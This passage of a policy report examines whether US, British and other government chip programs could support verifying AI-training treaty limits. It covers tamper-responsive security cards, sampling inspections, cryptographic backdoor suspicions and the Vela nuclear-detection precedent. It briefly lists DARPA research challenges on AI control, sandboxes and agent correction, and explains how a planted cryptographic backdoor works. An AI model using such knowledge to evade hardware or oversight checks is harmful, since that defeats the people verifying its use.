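The packaging awards are mostly stalled. The department paid one recipient $11.3 million for work up to April 2025, then stopped paying, although the recipient kept completing milestones until February 2026. It terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything. The third recipient had not received any money either. In July, officials were still deciding whether to change or cancel the two remaining awards.

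GAO mainly criticized the department for dismantling the programs before it had a detailed plan for replacing them. It took no position on whether Natcast was legal. GAO estimated that the department lost at least two years of planning time from the change of approach to the center alone, on top of the $64.1 million. It recommended plans and timelines for the center, the packaging program and an industry advisory committee that the department had allowed to lapse. The department agreed with all three recommendations and has until August 2027 to carry them out. It does not seem to have published a plan yet.

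### The security work that survives

NIST's internal projects fared best. One of the 65 is finished, and officials plan to continue the other 64. GAO counted 91 publications and 25 new or proposed standards, some still in progress.

It is hard to tell how many of these projects are about security. GAO describes one that is developing three-dimensional imaging of features below a chip's surface, for both manufacturing and security. This could help inspectors check the wiring and stacked chips that the German-led group's test did not cover. GAO does not report the images' resolution or whether anyone has used them to look for a hardware Trojan.

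NIST's page for its security challenge, *Grand Challenge 7*, listed no projects in August 2026. The page is probably incomplete, since GAO says the 65 projects align with NIST's seven challenges. NIST is also still working on traceability standards.

In September 2024, NIST announced 17 small-business awards averaging about $280,000 each. One went to The Provenance Chain Network, of Portland, Oregon, to develop software for tracking chips through the supply chain. The software manages verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a buyer can check without contacting the company that issued them. For example, a factory could sign a statement that it made a certain chip, and a packaging plant could sign another when the chip arrived. An inspector could use these statements to check a register of accelerators, but a dishonest factory could still sign a false one.

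Some of the other small-business projects might help inspectors indirectly. Sigray, a California company, received an award to make an X-ray source that performs ten times better than leading ones. Better compact sources could reduce the need to take chips to a synchrotron, although Sigray's project is about measuring transistor dimensions, not finding altered circuits.

The small-business projects were still running in May 2026, but their future was uncertain. Recipients had expected the chance to compete in spring 2025 for follow-on awards of up to $1.9 million. A year later, officials had not decided whether to offer any.

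### A new charter and a new funding call

The Commerce Department now plans to run the center itself, through NIST's CHIPS research office. NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), which the department released in April, repeats the duty to support metrology for security and supply-chain verification. It mentions this duty for both the center's research and its investment fund. But the charter does not commit the department to spend any money, and GAO found that it mostly restates the law without explaining how the center will comply. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation are supposed to be members, but as of May, Commerce officials had not contacted any of them about it.

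The money now comes mainly through a funding call, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026). It opened in September 2025, and NIST amended it in April 2026 to allow direct investments in companies. Its six priorities are semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, commercialization and standards. Security metrology is one of four topics under semiconductors, and "provenance and security standards" is one of four examples under standards.

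A team working on chip inspection could therefore apply. Projects must cost at least $10 million, which is also the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for adding flexHEG functions to existing machines. However, NIST may ask for shares, royalties or other financial returns. That could suit a company selling inspection microscopes, but a public set of reference chips would probably make little profit. Organizations from countries the US considers adversaries cannot take part, so this call rules out a joint project with a Chinese laboratory.

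The Commerce Department has so far chosen subjects other than security. The table combines GAO's figures with later announcements. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) describes the July awards, and *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (Evertiq, 2026) describes the October ones.

| Recipients | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | A new light source for printing chips |
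| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to develop chipmaking materials |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Chips for harsh environments |
| Nine preliminary awards | About $2 billion | Quantum computing |
| Seven preliminary awards, July 2026 | $874 million | AI, photonics and advanced computing |
| Four preliminary awards, October 2026 | Up to $389 million | Power chips, fusion electronics and purified quartz |

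Some of the quantum awards have since become final. Quantinuum finalized a $100 million award in September, according to Evertiq's *US firm Quantinuum finalizes $100 million CHIPS R&D award* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department signed final awards of up to $100 million for Atom Computing and up to $38 million for Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

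None of these awards appears to be for security metrology. The projects could include security work that the public summaries leave out, but the department has not presented such work as a goal of any of them.

The program still has enough money to fund security projects. The awards in the table add up to about $4.2 billion. If they all go ahead, roughly $6 billion of the original $11 billion would be left, though NIST will spend some of that on its own projects and administration. NIST closed the call for applications in September 2026 because of a computer upgrade and expected to reopen it in November. It then plans to accept applications until September 2029, so security projects could still receive funding.

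### What the Pentagon means by "secure"

The CHIPS Act also gave the Defense Department $2 billion, mainly for the Microelectronics Commons program. *Pentagon eyes microelectronics hubs across US to bolster chip industry* (Albon, 2023) describes it as a national network of universities, small companies and research organizations. The Pentagon organized it into regional hubs that develop new chip technology. These hubs might be a good place to prototype a guarantee processor, because small teams often struggle to get access to a chip factory. But the program was designed to strengthen American chip development, and verifying how people use chips does not seem to be among its main goals.

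A separate program, Secure Enclave, is meant to provide the military and intelligence agencies with a protected supply of advanced chips. Congress set aside $3.5 billion of the factory money for it in 2024. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reports that the aim was to create production capacity for military needs. The program's name is misleading for anyone interested in verification, because in chip design a secure enclave is a protected part of a chip, like the one lowRISC is developing in its COSMIC project.

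Secure Enclave chips could come with better records and a lower risk of foreign tampering than ordinary commercial chips. That would help the US military, which needs to know that the chips in its missiles will arrive and work, but it would not persuade a foreign inspector, who would probably not be allowed into the factory.

The Defense Department's section of the chip law, also on govinfo, similarly focuses on who makes a chip and whether the United States can rely on them. Its criteria for companies include experience with programs such as IARPA's Trusted Integrated Circuits, a commitment to defense work and a security risk that US agencies judge acceptable. The Commerce Department likewise considered supply-chain security when it chose factories to subsidize, and counted participation in the Trusted Foundry program as useful experience. A company could meet all of these criteria even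 if its accelerators kept no record of what they computed.

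## What do the programs leave unsolved when the chip's owner may cheat?

Most of the programs described so far protect a chip's buyer from threats such as counterfeiters, hackers and dishonest factories. In treaty verification, the suspect is the buyer, a state with its own laboratories. An inspector may also distrust the chip's maker, which could be a company from a rival country.

The programs did little about physical attacks by the owner. NIST's firmware guidelines and Arm's goals for Morello exclude them, and ARIA's cybersecurity call excludes physical side channels. AI accelerators are also vulnerable to physical attacks. A report by the research organization RAND, quoted by Ansari, found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on secure-computing features in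 current use.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid licensing costs to look mainly for weak firmware. A well-funded private group could also buy equipment to measure power use or cause voltage glitches. A state could edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari would try to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and rely on tamper evidence against states.

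### A card that erases its own keys

Banks and government agencies already use hardware security modules, which store keys and use them to sign or encrypt data. A module has to keep its secrets from anyone who gets hold of the device. The US government certifies these modules under FIPS 140, which has four levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a Level 4 module must detect and respond to tampering anywhere on its enclosure. Tech Monitor reports that IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach that level.

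IBM (2023) describes how a later card, the 4770, protects its keys:

1. A small memory, which a battery keeps powered, holds a master key. The card uses this to encrypt the private key that proves its identity.
2. Circuits constantly check an envelope around the card for any penetration. Other sensors measure temperature and voltage.
3. If someone pierces the envelope, or a reading goes far outside the normal range, the card erases the master key in less than a millisecond.
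4. The card cannot finish starting up without the erased secrets, so it never works again.

Smaller deviations only stop the card until conditions return to normal.

| Condition | Card stops temporarily | Card destroys its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0°C | Below −38°C |
| Heat | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| Voltage on the 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery voltage | No such limit | Below 2.4 V |

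The sensors detect known attacks. For example, an attacker might freeze a card before cutting its power, because memory chips keep their contents longer when they are very cold.

IBM claims that the card keeps its secrets despite "foreseeable" attacks, but a state laboratory might find one that IBM did not foresee. NIST's *Certificate #4558* for the card marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. In FIPS 140-2, the version IBM used, that category includes power analysis and other side channels, so the Level 4 rating does not show that the card resists them. AMD says the newer FIPS 140-3 requires Level 4 modules to protect against deliberately induced faults.

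Certification would also be awkward to maintain under a treaty. It covers only the listed firmware, so each update needs a new validation. The 4770's certificate was set to expire on September 21, 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the earlier 4769, is already on a historical list because it expired, not because anyone broke the card. A treaty lasting decades would need a body to keep testing the modules.

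### Why an accelerator is harder to enclose

An accelerator gives off far more heat than a security card. The IBM card draws its power from its slot, and a standard slot of that type supplies at most 75 watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, 16 times as much. If cooling fails, the chip can heat up within seconds. With limits like IBM's, an accelerator would shut down harmlessly at one temperature and be destroyed at another only seven degrees higher.

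Voltage sensors would also be harder to design. Chips like the B200 run at roughly 1 volt, so at 1,200 watts they draw about 1,200 amps. That current can change suddenly when a training job moves from calculation to communication, and the sensors would have to distinguish the resulting voltage dips from a voltage glitch.

The IBM card exchanges data with its host over one standard connection, while an H100 also has much faster links to neighboring GPUs. An attacker could tap those wires where they leave the enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes encrypting whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but not that it could be secure enough at an acceptable cost. They also mentioned a prototype built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It did not meet all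 of their security requirements, but was a starting point for other researchers.

Repairs are also a problem. IBM's card has no maintenance role, so nobody is authorized to open it, fix it and put it back into service. A bank can buy another card, but a data center under the same rule would lose an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. Some of these losses would be accidental, since accidents can also trigger the sensors, according to IBM's manual for the 4769. Suppose false alarms destroyed one accelerator in 1,000 each year. A cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 of them, or $3 million worth at $30,000 each. A large AI company could afford that, but a saboteur who learned to trigger the sensors could do much more damage.

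### Inspecting a random sample

Tamper-evident enclosures avoid some of these problems because they only have to keep marks of tampering for an inspector to find. They need no battery and can't destroy a chip by accident. Technicians could open one for repairs while an inspector watched, then seal it again. The seals need to be hard to replace, and AMD notes that FIPS 140-3 requires uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals from Level 3 upward.

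An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. The calculation is the same as for false entries in a register. If a state has altered 1% of its accelerators and the inspector's test never fails, the chance of missing every altered chip first falls below 5% at 299 inspections:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

So 299 random inspections would find at least one altered chip with 95% probability. Cluster size hardly matters at this rate. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the inspector would need 294 inspections, slightly fewer because the inspector never checks the same chip twice.

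A real test will miss some altered chips. If it catches a share *s* of them, each inspection has a probability of 0.01 × *s* of finding one. The chance of at least one detection in *n* inspections is then

1 − (1 − 0.01*s*)ⁿ.

| Altered chips the test catches | Chance that 299 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 90% | 93% | 332 |
| 70% | 88% | 427 |
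| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

A mediocre test can therefore be useful if the inspector checks more chips. But the formula assumes each altered chip has the same independent chance of being caught. If the owner finds a way to open the enclosure without leaving marks, and uses it on every altered chip, the test will miss all of them no matter how many the inspector examines. Similarly, when the German-led group compared chips with their designs, all three changes it missed were of the same kind.

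Flagged chips would again need a second, more reliable test. If the first test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips, testing 299 chips from an honest state has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Whether 1% is the right share of altered chips to look for depends on the size of the stock. In the cluster of 10,000 accelerators from the opening example, 1% is 100 chips, which would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. For a state with a million accelerators, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough to pass that limit in 29 days. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips has to check about 3% of the stock, whatever its size, which means 300 chips out of 10,000 or 30,000 out of a million.

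Aarne and Petrie also suggest sampling about one in 1,000 finished devices at the factory and testing them, including whether they disable themselves when someone tampers with them. They calculate that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Testing three in 1,000 would raise that to 95%. They would then send each customer a random mix of devices, so that a state that had corrupted one batch could not simply buy it.

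Sampling gives secrets much weaker protection. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. A 3% sample would miss that device 97% of the time, and finding it later would not undo the theft. So tamper evidence with regular inspections may be enough to police a limit on computation, but a treaty that relied on chips to keep model weights secret would need a tamper response.

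### When the verifier distrusts the maker

Inspecting chips for tampering would not help if the maker had built a weakness into every one of them. Other countries have some reason to worry that American security products contain such weaknesses, although at least one long-standing suspicion has turned out to be almost certainly wrong.

In 1993, the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted data but gave the government access through a key escrow system. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that researchers found serious flaws in the system and that the backdoor undermined users' confidence. Nvidia has an interest in this account, because it uses it to argue against kill switches in its own products. But the government's access was openly part of the design, and a foreign buyer could refuse the chip.

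A hidden backdoor is harder to refuse. Dual EC (Dual_EC_DRBG) was a random number generator in a US standard. Computers use random numbers to make keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC, but Aarne and Petrie describe this as speculation.

The weakness lies in two published constants that may have a secret relationship. In a toy version, the constants are 5 and 10, and every result is the remainder after division by 23:

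1. The generator starts with a secret number, 7. It publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17.
2. It calculates its next secret number from 10⁷, which leaves 14.
3. With large enough numbers, an outsider who sees the 17 has no practical way to find the 14.
4. The designer knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³. Raising the published 17 to the third power also leaves 14, so the designer now has the secret number and can predict all later output.

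The real generator used elliptic curves and far larger numbers. Its constants would have looked equally random with or without a secret relationship between them, so an inspector could not have ruled one out by studying the design alone.

The curves that NIST standardized in 2000 raised a similar suspicion. Many systems use them for digital signatures, including IBM's 4770, which uses one to check commands from administrators. A published number called a seed determines part of each curve's formula. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining how it chose them, so it could in theory have tried many seeds until it found a curve that only it knew how to break.

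Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled the question in October. The company's AI model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reproduced the result and estimated that the NSA would have had only about 2³⁰ options, even if it had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. The best-known theory of how the agency could have planted a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. Nobody knows yet why about half of the valid seeds were never published.

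Specialists had mostly trusted the curves already, but Valsorda writes that the suspicion still harmed confidence in sound cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) describe an earlier case in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. In the early 1990s, supporters of a rival system, who had a commercial interest in the claim, accused the NSA of hiding a backdoor in another signature method.

Suspicion about the curves lasted longer because records were missing. A longtime NSA employee wrongly remembered making the seeds from a joke phrase. Treaty designers could avoid this problem by choosing such numbers together. Each state would pick a random number and publish its hash, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them into a seed. Neither state could steer the result, because each would have fixed its own number before seeing the other's. Most other design choices are harder to settle. Aarne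 and Petrie think deliberate weaknesses could be even harder to spot in physical defenses than in cryptography, because the science behind physical defenses is less developed.

### China's questions about the H20

AI chips now face the same suspicion. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

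The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over a possible backdoor in its H20 chip does not seem to have published evidence of one. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The summons came about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, so trade politics may have been part of the reason. Still, the episode shows how a buyer might react to a verification feature in an American chip. The buyer could find it hard to tell hardware that reports its location or activity to a treaty body from hardware that reports to Washington.

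Nvidia objects most strongly to controls that someone else can operate without the user's consent, but it accepts optional software that monitors a GPU with the owner's knowledge. A meter that only signed a count, which the owner could read before handing it over, would avoid much of this objection. Under the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the chip would likewise send nothing out without the owner's permission, and it could run without an internet connection. However, their design also destroys an accelerator if it detects tampering, and a buyer could reasonably worry that someone else might be able to trigger that.

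Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for rival blocs to reach a design they both trust. Experts from each bloc could review an existing design and demand a reason for every choice, or develop a new one together. If the blocs refused to cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave matching answers. A trusted enclosure would still have to protect the part that compares the answers. For this, they suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

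They think buyers might accept the extra expense, for example if security added 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%. But the arrangement would also let either bloc stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor give wrong answers. A simpler option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would then have a strong reason to make them hard to open.

### The missing meter

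To check a limit on training, a rival would need a total of each accelerator's computation that it could trust. None of the programs reviewed here appears to have produced a way to measure that total. Their public documents cover a chip's design, origin, firmware and memory safety, and DARPA's SIEVE program worked on proofs about declared computations. As of April 2026, Ansari still described on-chip metering as a research problem with no working prototype. Classified work may exist, but a rival would not be reassured by a meter whose design was kept secret.

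Some of the parts exist, but in separate devices. The H100 has counters for its operations, but firmware can access them. IBM's card could protect a total from its owner, but it cannot count another chip's operations.

Ansari describes one proposal that would spread the meter across the accelerator in thousands of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops the circuits it controls until it receives a new license. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all. Ansari also doubts that such small blocks have room for defenses against side channels and glitches.

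An inspector could instead bring their own equipment and measure the chip from outside, without having to trust the chip's maker. Kimpson's current probe works this way, but it looks for hidden training and does not count operations.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If a project started in January 2027, inspectors could expect to rely on the meters between mid-2032 and early 2035.

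## Why is none of the programs aimed at treaty compliance?

No public program in the United States, Britain, the EU or China appears to list verifying an AI agreement among its purposes. The evidence is strongest for the American and British programs, which publish detailed goals. Chinese research plans are harder for outsiders to search, and any of these governments could be doing classified work.

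Britain has come closest, but only with a paper ARIA commissioned on using flexHEG in agreements between states. The EU's AI Act regulates companies that offer models in Europe, not other governments.

The agencies' mandates may exclude research on treaty compliance, or the agencies may have no customer for the results. Their governments may not want such treaties. Most of the programs also began before AI chips became a subject of diplomacy. Project Vela is a good test of these explanations, because DARPA (then ARPA), which later funded AISS and SHIELD, began this research on detecting nuclear tests in 1959, four years before the first treaty to ban any of them.

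### What AI Forge leaves out

AI Forge, a program that DARPA announced in June 2026, shows which AI problems American security agencies now consider urgent. DARPA's partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University teams will do the research with access to leading companies' models and computing power, according to DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge*, sets 15 challenges.

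| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding why an AI system does what it does) | Finding the causes of a model's behavior; tracing failures that follow long interactions; automating explanations; auditing AI agents; evaluating AI used for science |
| Control (keeping a system within its operator's intentions) | Models that know when to ask for help; provenance; secure sandboxes; correcting agents while they run; tests that predict real performance |
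| Robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks) | Corrupted training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; better benchmarks |

None of the 15 is about verification between states. The agenda often uses the word "verifiable", but there it refers to evidence for the people who operate or approve an AI system.

DARPA's challenge on provenance comes closest to treaty compliance. DARPA wants a complete record of an AI system from training to deployment, so that its users can answer questions such as "What exactly is running?" An inspector would ask the same question, but DARPA is worried about a flawed component or a careless update, while an inspector has to worry that the owner has falsified the record. Some of the research could still help inspectors. For example, the reproducible training pipelines that DARPA suggests would make it easier to re-run part of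 a declared training job.

The White House chose the three areas in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led program on them. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on the challenges. These agencies mainly need AI that they themselves can rely on. DARPA plans to update the agenda every six months, so it could add verification if the government asked for it.

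### What governments have said about AI agreements

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that many other leaders at the meetings wanted more cooperation. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive".

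These statements are about who should be in charge of AI and don't reject verification in general. The October statement predicts that AI will increase confidence in arms control agreements and calls on other states to hold treaty violators accountable. It also leaves room for deals between individual countries.

The United States has since begun to discuss AI with China. President Trump and President Xi talked about AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of regular trade consultations.

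Later that month, after a second summit, the two governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions verification. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

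In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would also be very hard to check. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules for AI-enabled weapons as having only "limited" verifiability, even after five years of serious effort. The researchers think that rules for computation in data centers, which states can't verify today, would become verifiable in that time. So the presidents have started with a kind of rule that research on AI chips would probably do the least to help verify.

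China has been more open to international institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation in July 2025. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. But Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and the Chinese government had already questioned Nvidia about backdoors in the H20. Given these suspicions, Beijing might not welcome verification hardware designed in America.

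Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, then joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. None of the three governments appears to have publicly asked for hardware to verify a limit on AI.

### How the test ban led to Vela

Verification also held up the first negotiations on nuclear weapons. From 1946, the United States wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how a test ban became a possible first step. President Eisenhower insisted that scientists from both sides first agree on how to monitor it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed technical talks as a delaying tactic but accepted them in 1958.

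The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a control system was feasible, though they had seismic measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test. Negotiations on a treaty began on October 31, 1958. By then the United States had completed another series of tests, and the new measurements suggested that small underground explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

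The two sides drew different conclusions from the same explosions. If *Y* is an explosion's yield in kilotons of TNT and *M* is its magnitude on the earthquake scale, the American scientists' formula was

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*,

and the Soviet scientists' formula was

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. This small difference had a large effect on the estimated number of earthquakes because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. By the American estimate, a monitoring system would have to rule out about eight times as many earthquakes.

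The US government responded with research. According to a 1975 history of ARPA (now DARPA) by Richard J. Barber Associates, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel on underground tests in December 1958 at the State Department's suggestion. Another panel had already studied high-altitude tests. Both panels recommended intensive research, and the Defense Department accepted responsibility for it in April 1959.

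The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear weapons, had much of the necessary expertise. But some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limits on testing, so it could not lead the work. On September 2, 1959, the Secretary of Defense gave the job to ARPA, which issued its first work order a month later.

Eisenhower considered Vela a high priority. He wanted ARPA to improve detection, not just find its limits. The State Department added that the Soviet Union would be able to see the results, so the United States could show it was making a serious effort.

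### What Vela built

ARPA's first assignment consisted of seven tasks that came out of the test-ban negotiations. As an illustration, the table pairs each task with a possible equivalent for AI chips.

| Vela's task | Possible equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Equip seismic stations around the world with standard instruments | Develop standard sensors for data centers |
| Study how to detect underground tests | Study how to detect hidden training runs |
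| Test and improve the monitoring stations proposed in Geneva | Build guarantee processors and try to break them |
| Set off underground explosions to collect data | Run secret training jobs on a test cluster |
| Set up a center to collect and share seismic data | Share recordings of power use and network traffic |
| Do research for the negotiators on request | Do the same for AI negotiators |
| Develop methods for on-site inspection | Develop ways to inspect chips and enclosures |

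Some of this work was risky for the negotiations. Eisenhower's science advisers warned him that nuclear explosions for seismic research could damage America's position in world opinion if the talks failed, according to a presentation enclosed with a letter from the Secretary of State (Herter, in *Letter From Herter to McCone*). Secret training jobs on a government's own test cluster would be much less provocative than those explosions.

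ARPA also wanted satellites that could detect tests in space. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, thought the satellites' supporters had badly underestimated the cost, and that it was "basically nonsense" to expect Soviet tests behind the sun or the moon. The Defense Department approved only a modest satellite program in 1960. According to the ARPA history, York was wrong about the cost, and the satellites were among Vela's great successes.

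According to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), Los Alamos designed Vela's detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, Sandia built the electronics that processed their signals, and TRW made the satellites for the Air Force. The first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about 60,000 miles up and on opposite sides of the Earth. Later ones also monitored the atmosphere. The Air Force took over the program in 1971, and the last satellite operated until 1984.

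The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force a week before the first launch, so the satellites can't have persuaded anyone to sign it. Barth gives much of the credit to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed both sides toward arms control. But Vela's researchers had made progress on the ground. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (F.A.S. Newsletter, 1963) reports that at congressional hearings in March 1963, they described considerable advances in detection over the previous two years.

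The 1963 test ban treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the two sides had not agreed on how to detect small explosions. Research could therefore make some limits easier to accept without settling every dispute. In the 1959 talks, every scientist's view of the evidence had matched his country's position. An AI program would face the same danger if each side tested verification hardware by itself.

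### Mandates and timing

An agency's mandate affects which projects it starts. DARPA says it serves "national defense and the U.S. warfighter", and *The DARPA Model* notes that the agency selects projects for their potential to create a new capability or meet a defense need. NIST mostly serves American industry and federal agencies, and the NSF directorate behind AI Forge aims to advance American competitiveness. ARIA is supposed to benefit Britain, but its directors have much more freedom to choose their subjects.

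None of these mandates seems to rule out treaty verification. DARPA describes its mission on the same page as its account of Vela (DARPA's *Vela*). Knowing whether a rival has tested a nuclear weapon is a defense need, and so is knowing whether it has secretly trained a powerful AI model. In the 1950s, as Barth notes, the Defense Department opposed steps toward a test ban, but it still ran the verification research after the White House made that research a priority.

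ARPA was in a weak position at the time, losing its space projects and facing calls from critics to abolish it. Today's DARPA could take on a similar assignment at least as easily.

Timing is a better explanation for the older programs than for the newer ones. DARPA designed TRUST, SHIELD and AISS before AI chips became a diplomatic issue, and Congress was mainly concerned with domestic supply when it wrote the chip research law. But AI Forge and Britain's hardware plan both came out in June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation.

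It may still be too early for a program like Vela. ARPA received the Vela assignment ten months after formal test-ban negotiations began, while the first American-Chinese dialogue on AI under Trump took place only in September 2026. So far, the two sides have agreed only to exchange views, not to negotiate a limit.

### Who would use the results without a treaty?

The lack of an AI treaty body is a weak explanation for why no program is aimed at treaty compliance, because ARPA had no treaty organization to work for either. Its immediate customer was an Air Force office that was already responsible for detecting nuclear tests and had drafted the research proposals.

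The Air Force could use Vela's results even if the test-ban negotiations failed. In the *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), the panel on high-altitude tests recommended studying a system, including satellites, that could gather intelligence on Soviet tests in space if such tests stayed legal. The panel also said that engineering work on space detection was necessary whatever the government decided about its own tests.

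A guarantee processor would be much less useful without an agreement. Another country can detect a nuclear explosion from a distance by its radiation or seismic waves, but a training run looks much like other heavy computing from outside the building. The Oxford researchers conclude that unilateral methods are "of limited use" for verifying computation, although they can reveal the broad outlines of a country's data centers. A verifier can learn what the chips are doing only if the other state admits inspectors or accepts special hardware.

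An intelligence agency might pay for better ways to find data centers, but it would have little reason to develop a meter that China could refuse to install. Export enforcement might create another customer for some of the technology.

The need for cooperation makes it harder to find a customer, but it doesn't prevent research. The United States could build prototypes, install them in its own data centers and pay outsiders to attack them. In 1959, the Panel on Seismic Improvement wanted new instruments installed in the world's existing seismic stations within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S."

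The results would be more useful to a treaty if rivals could study them, as the State Department intended for Vela. Today's programs are often more closed. For example, NIST's current funding call excludes organizations from countries the United States considers adversaries.

### The missing request

The biggest difference from 1959 is that nobody in power seems to have asked for the technology. Eisenhower supported a particular ban, and his government refused to sign one without an effective control system, as *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains. Researchers therefore knew they had to detect explosions above a certain size and tell them apart from earthquakes.

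AI researchers have no agreed treaty terms to design for. A limit on the size of training runs would require a trustworthy count of operations, while a ban on certain uses would require evidence about what a model was doing. Engineers can develop parts that would help with both, such as tamper-evident enclosures, but an agency would find it hard to set requirements for a complete system before its government had decided what to limit.

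Government policy is therefore the best explanation, and the lack of a customer who could use the technology without a treaty makes the problem worse. Mandates and timing matter less. This conclusion rests heavily on one historical case, Vela, which had unusual advantages, including a president who took a personal interest in it. But Vela shows that an agency with a military mandate can develop verification technology years before a treaty exists.

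Waiting for a treaty could also make one harder to reach. If the Oxford estimate is right, governments that agreed on a limit for data centers before starting the research would need about five years of serious work before they could verify the limit. Eisenhower wanted to avoid that kind of delay. He told Khrushchev in April 1958 that if experts settled the practical details first, an agreement "could begin to operate very shortly after it was signed and ratified".

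## Has export control created a demand for verifiable chips?

The US Commerce Department needs to know where American AI chips are, whether or not there is an AI treaty. It has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of them there. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls, so it is the nearest equivalent to the Air Force office that was waiting for Vela's results.

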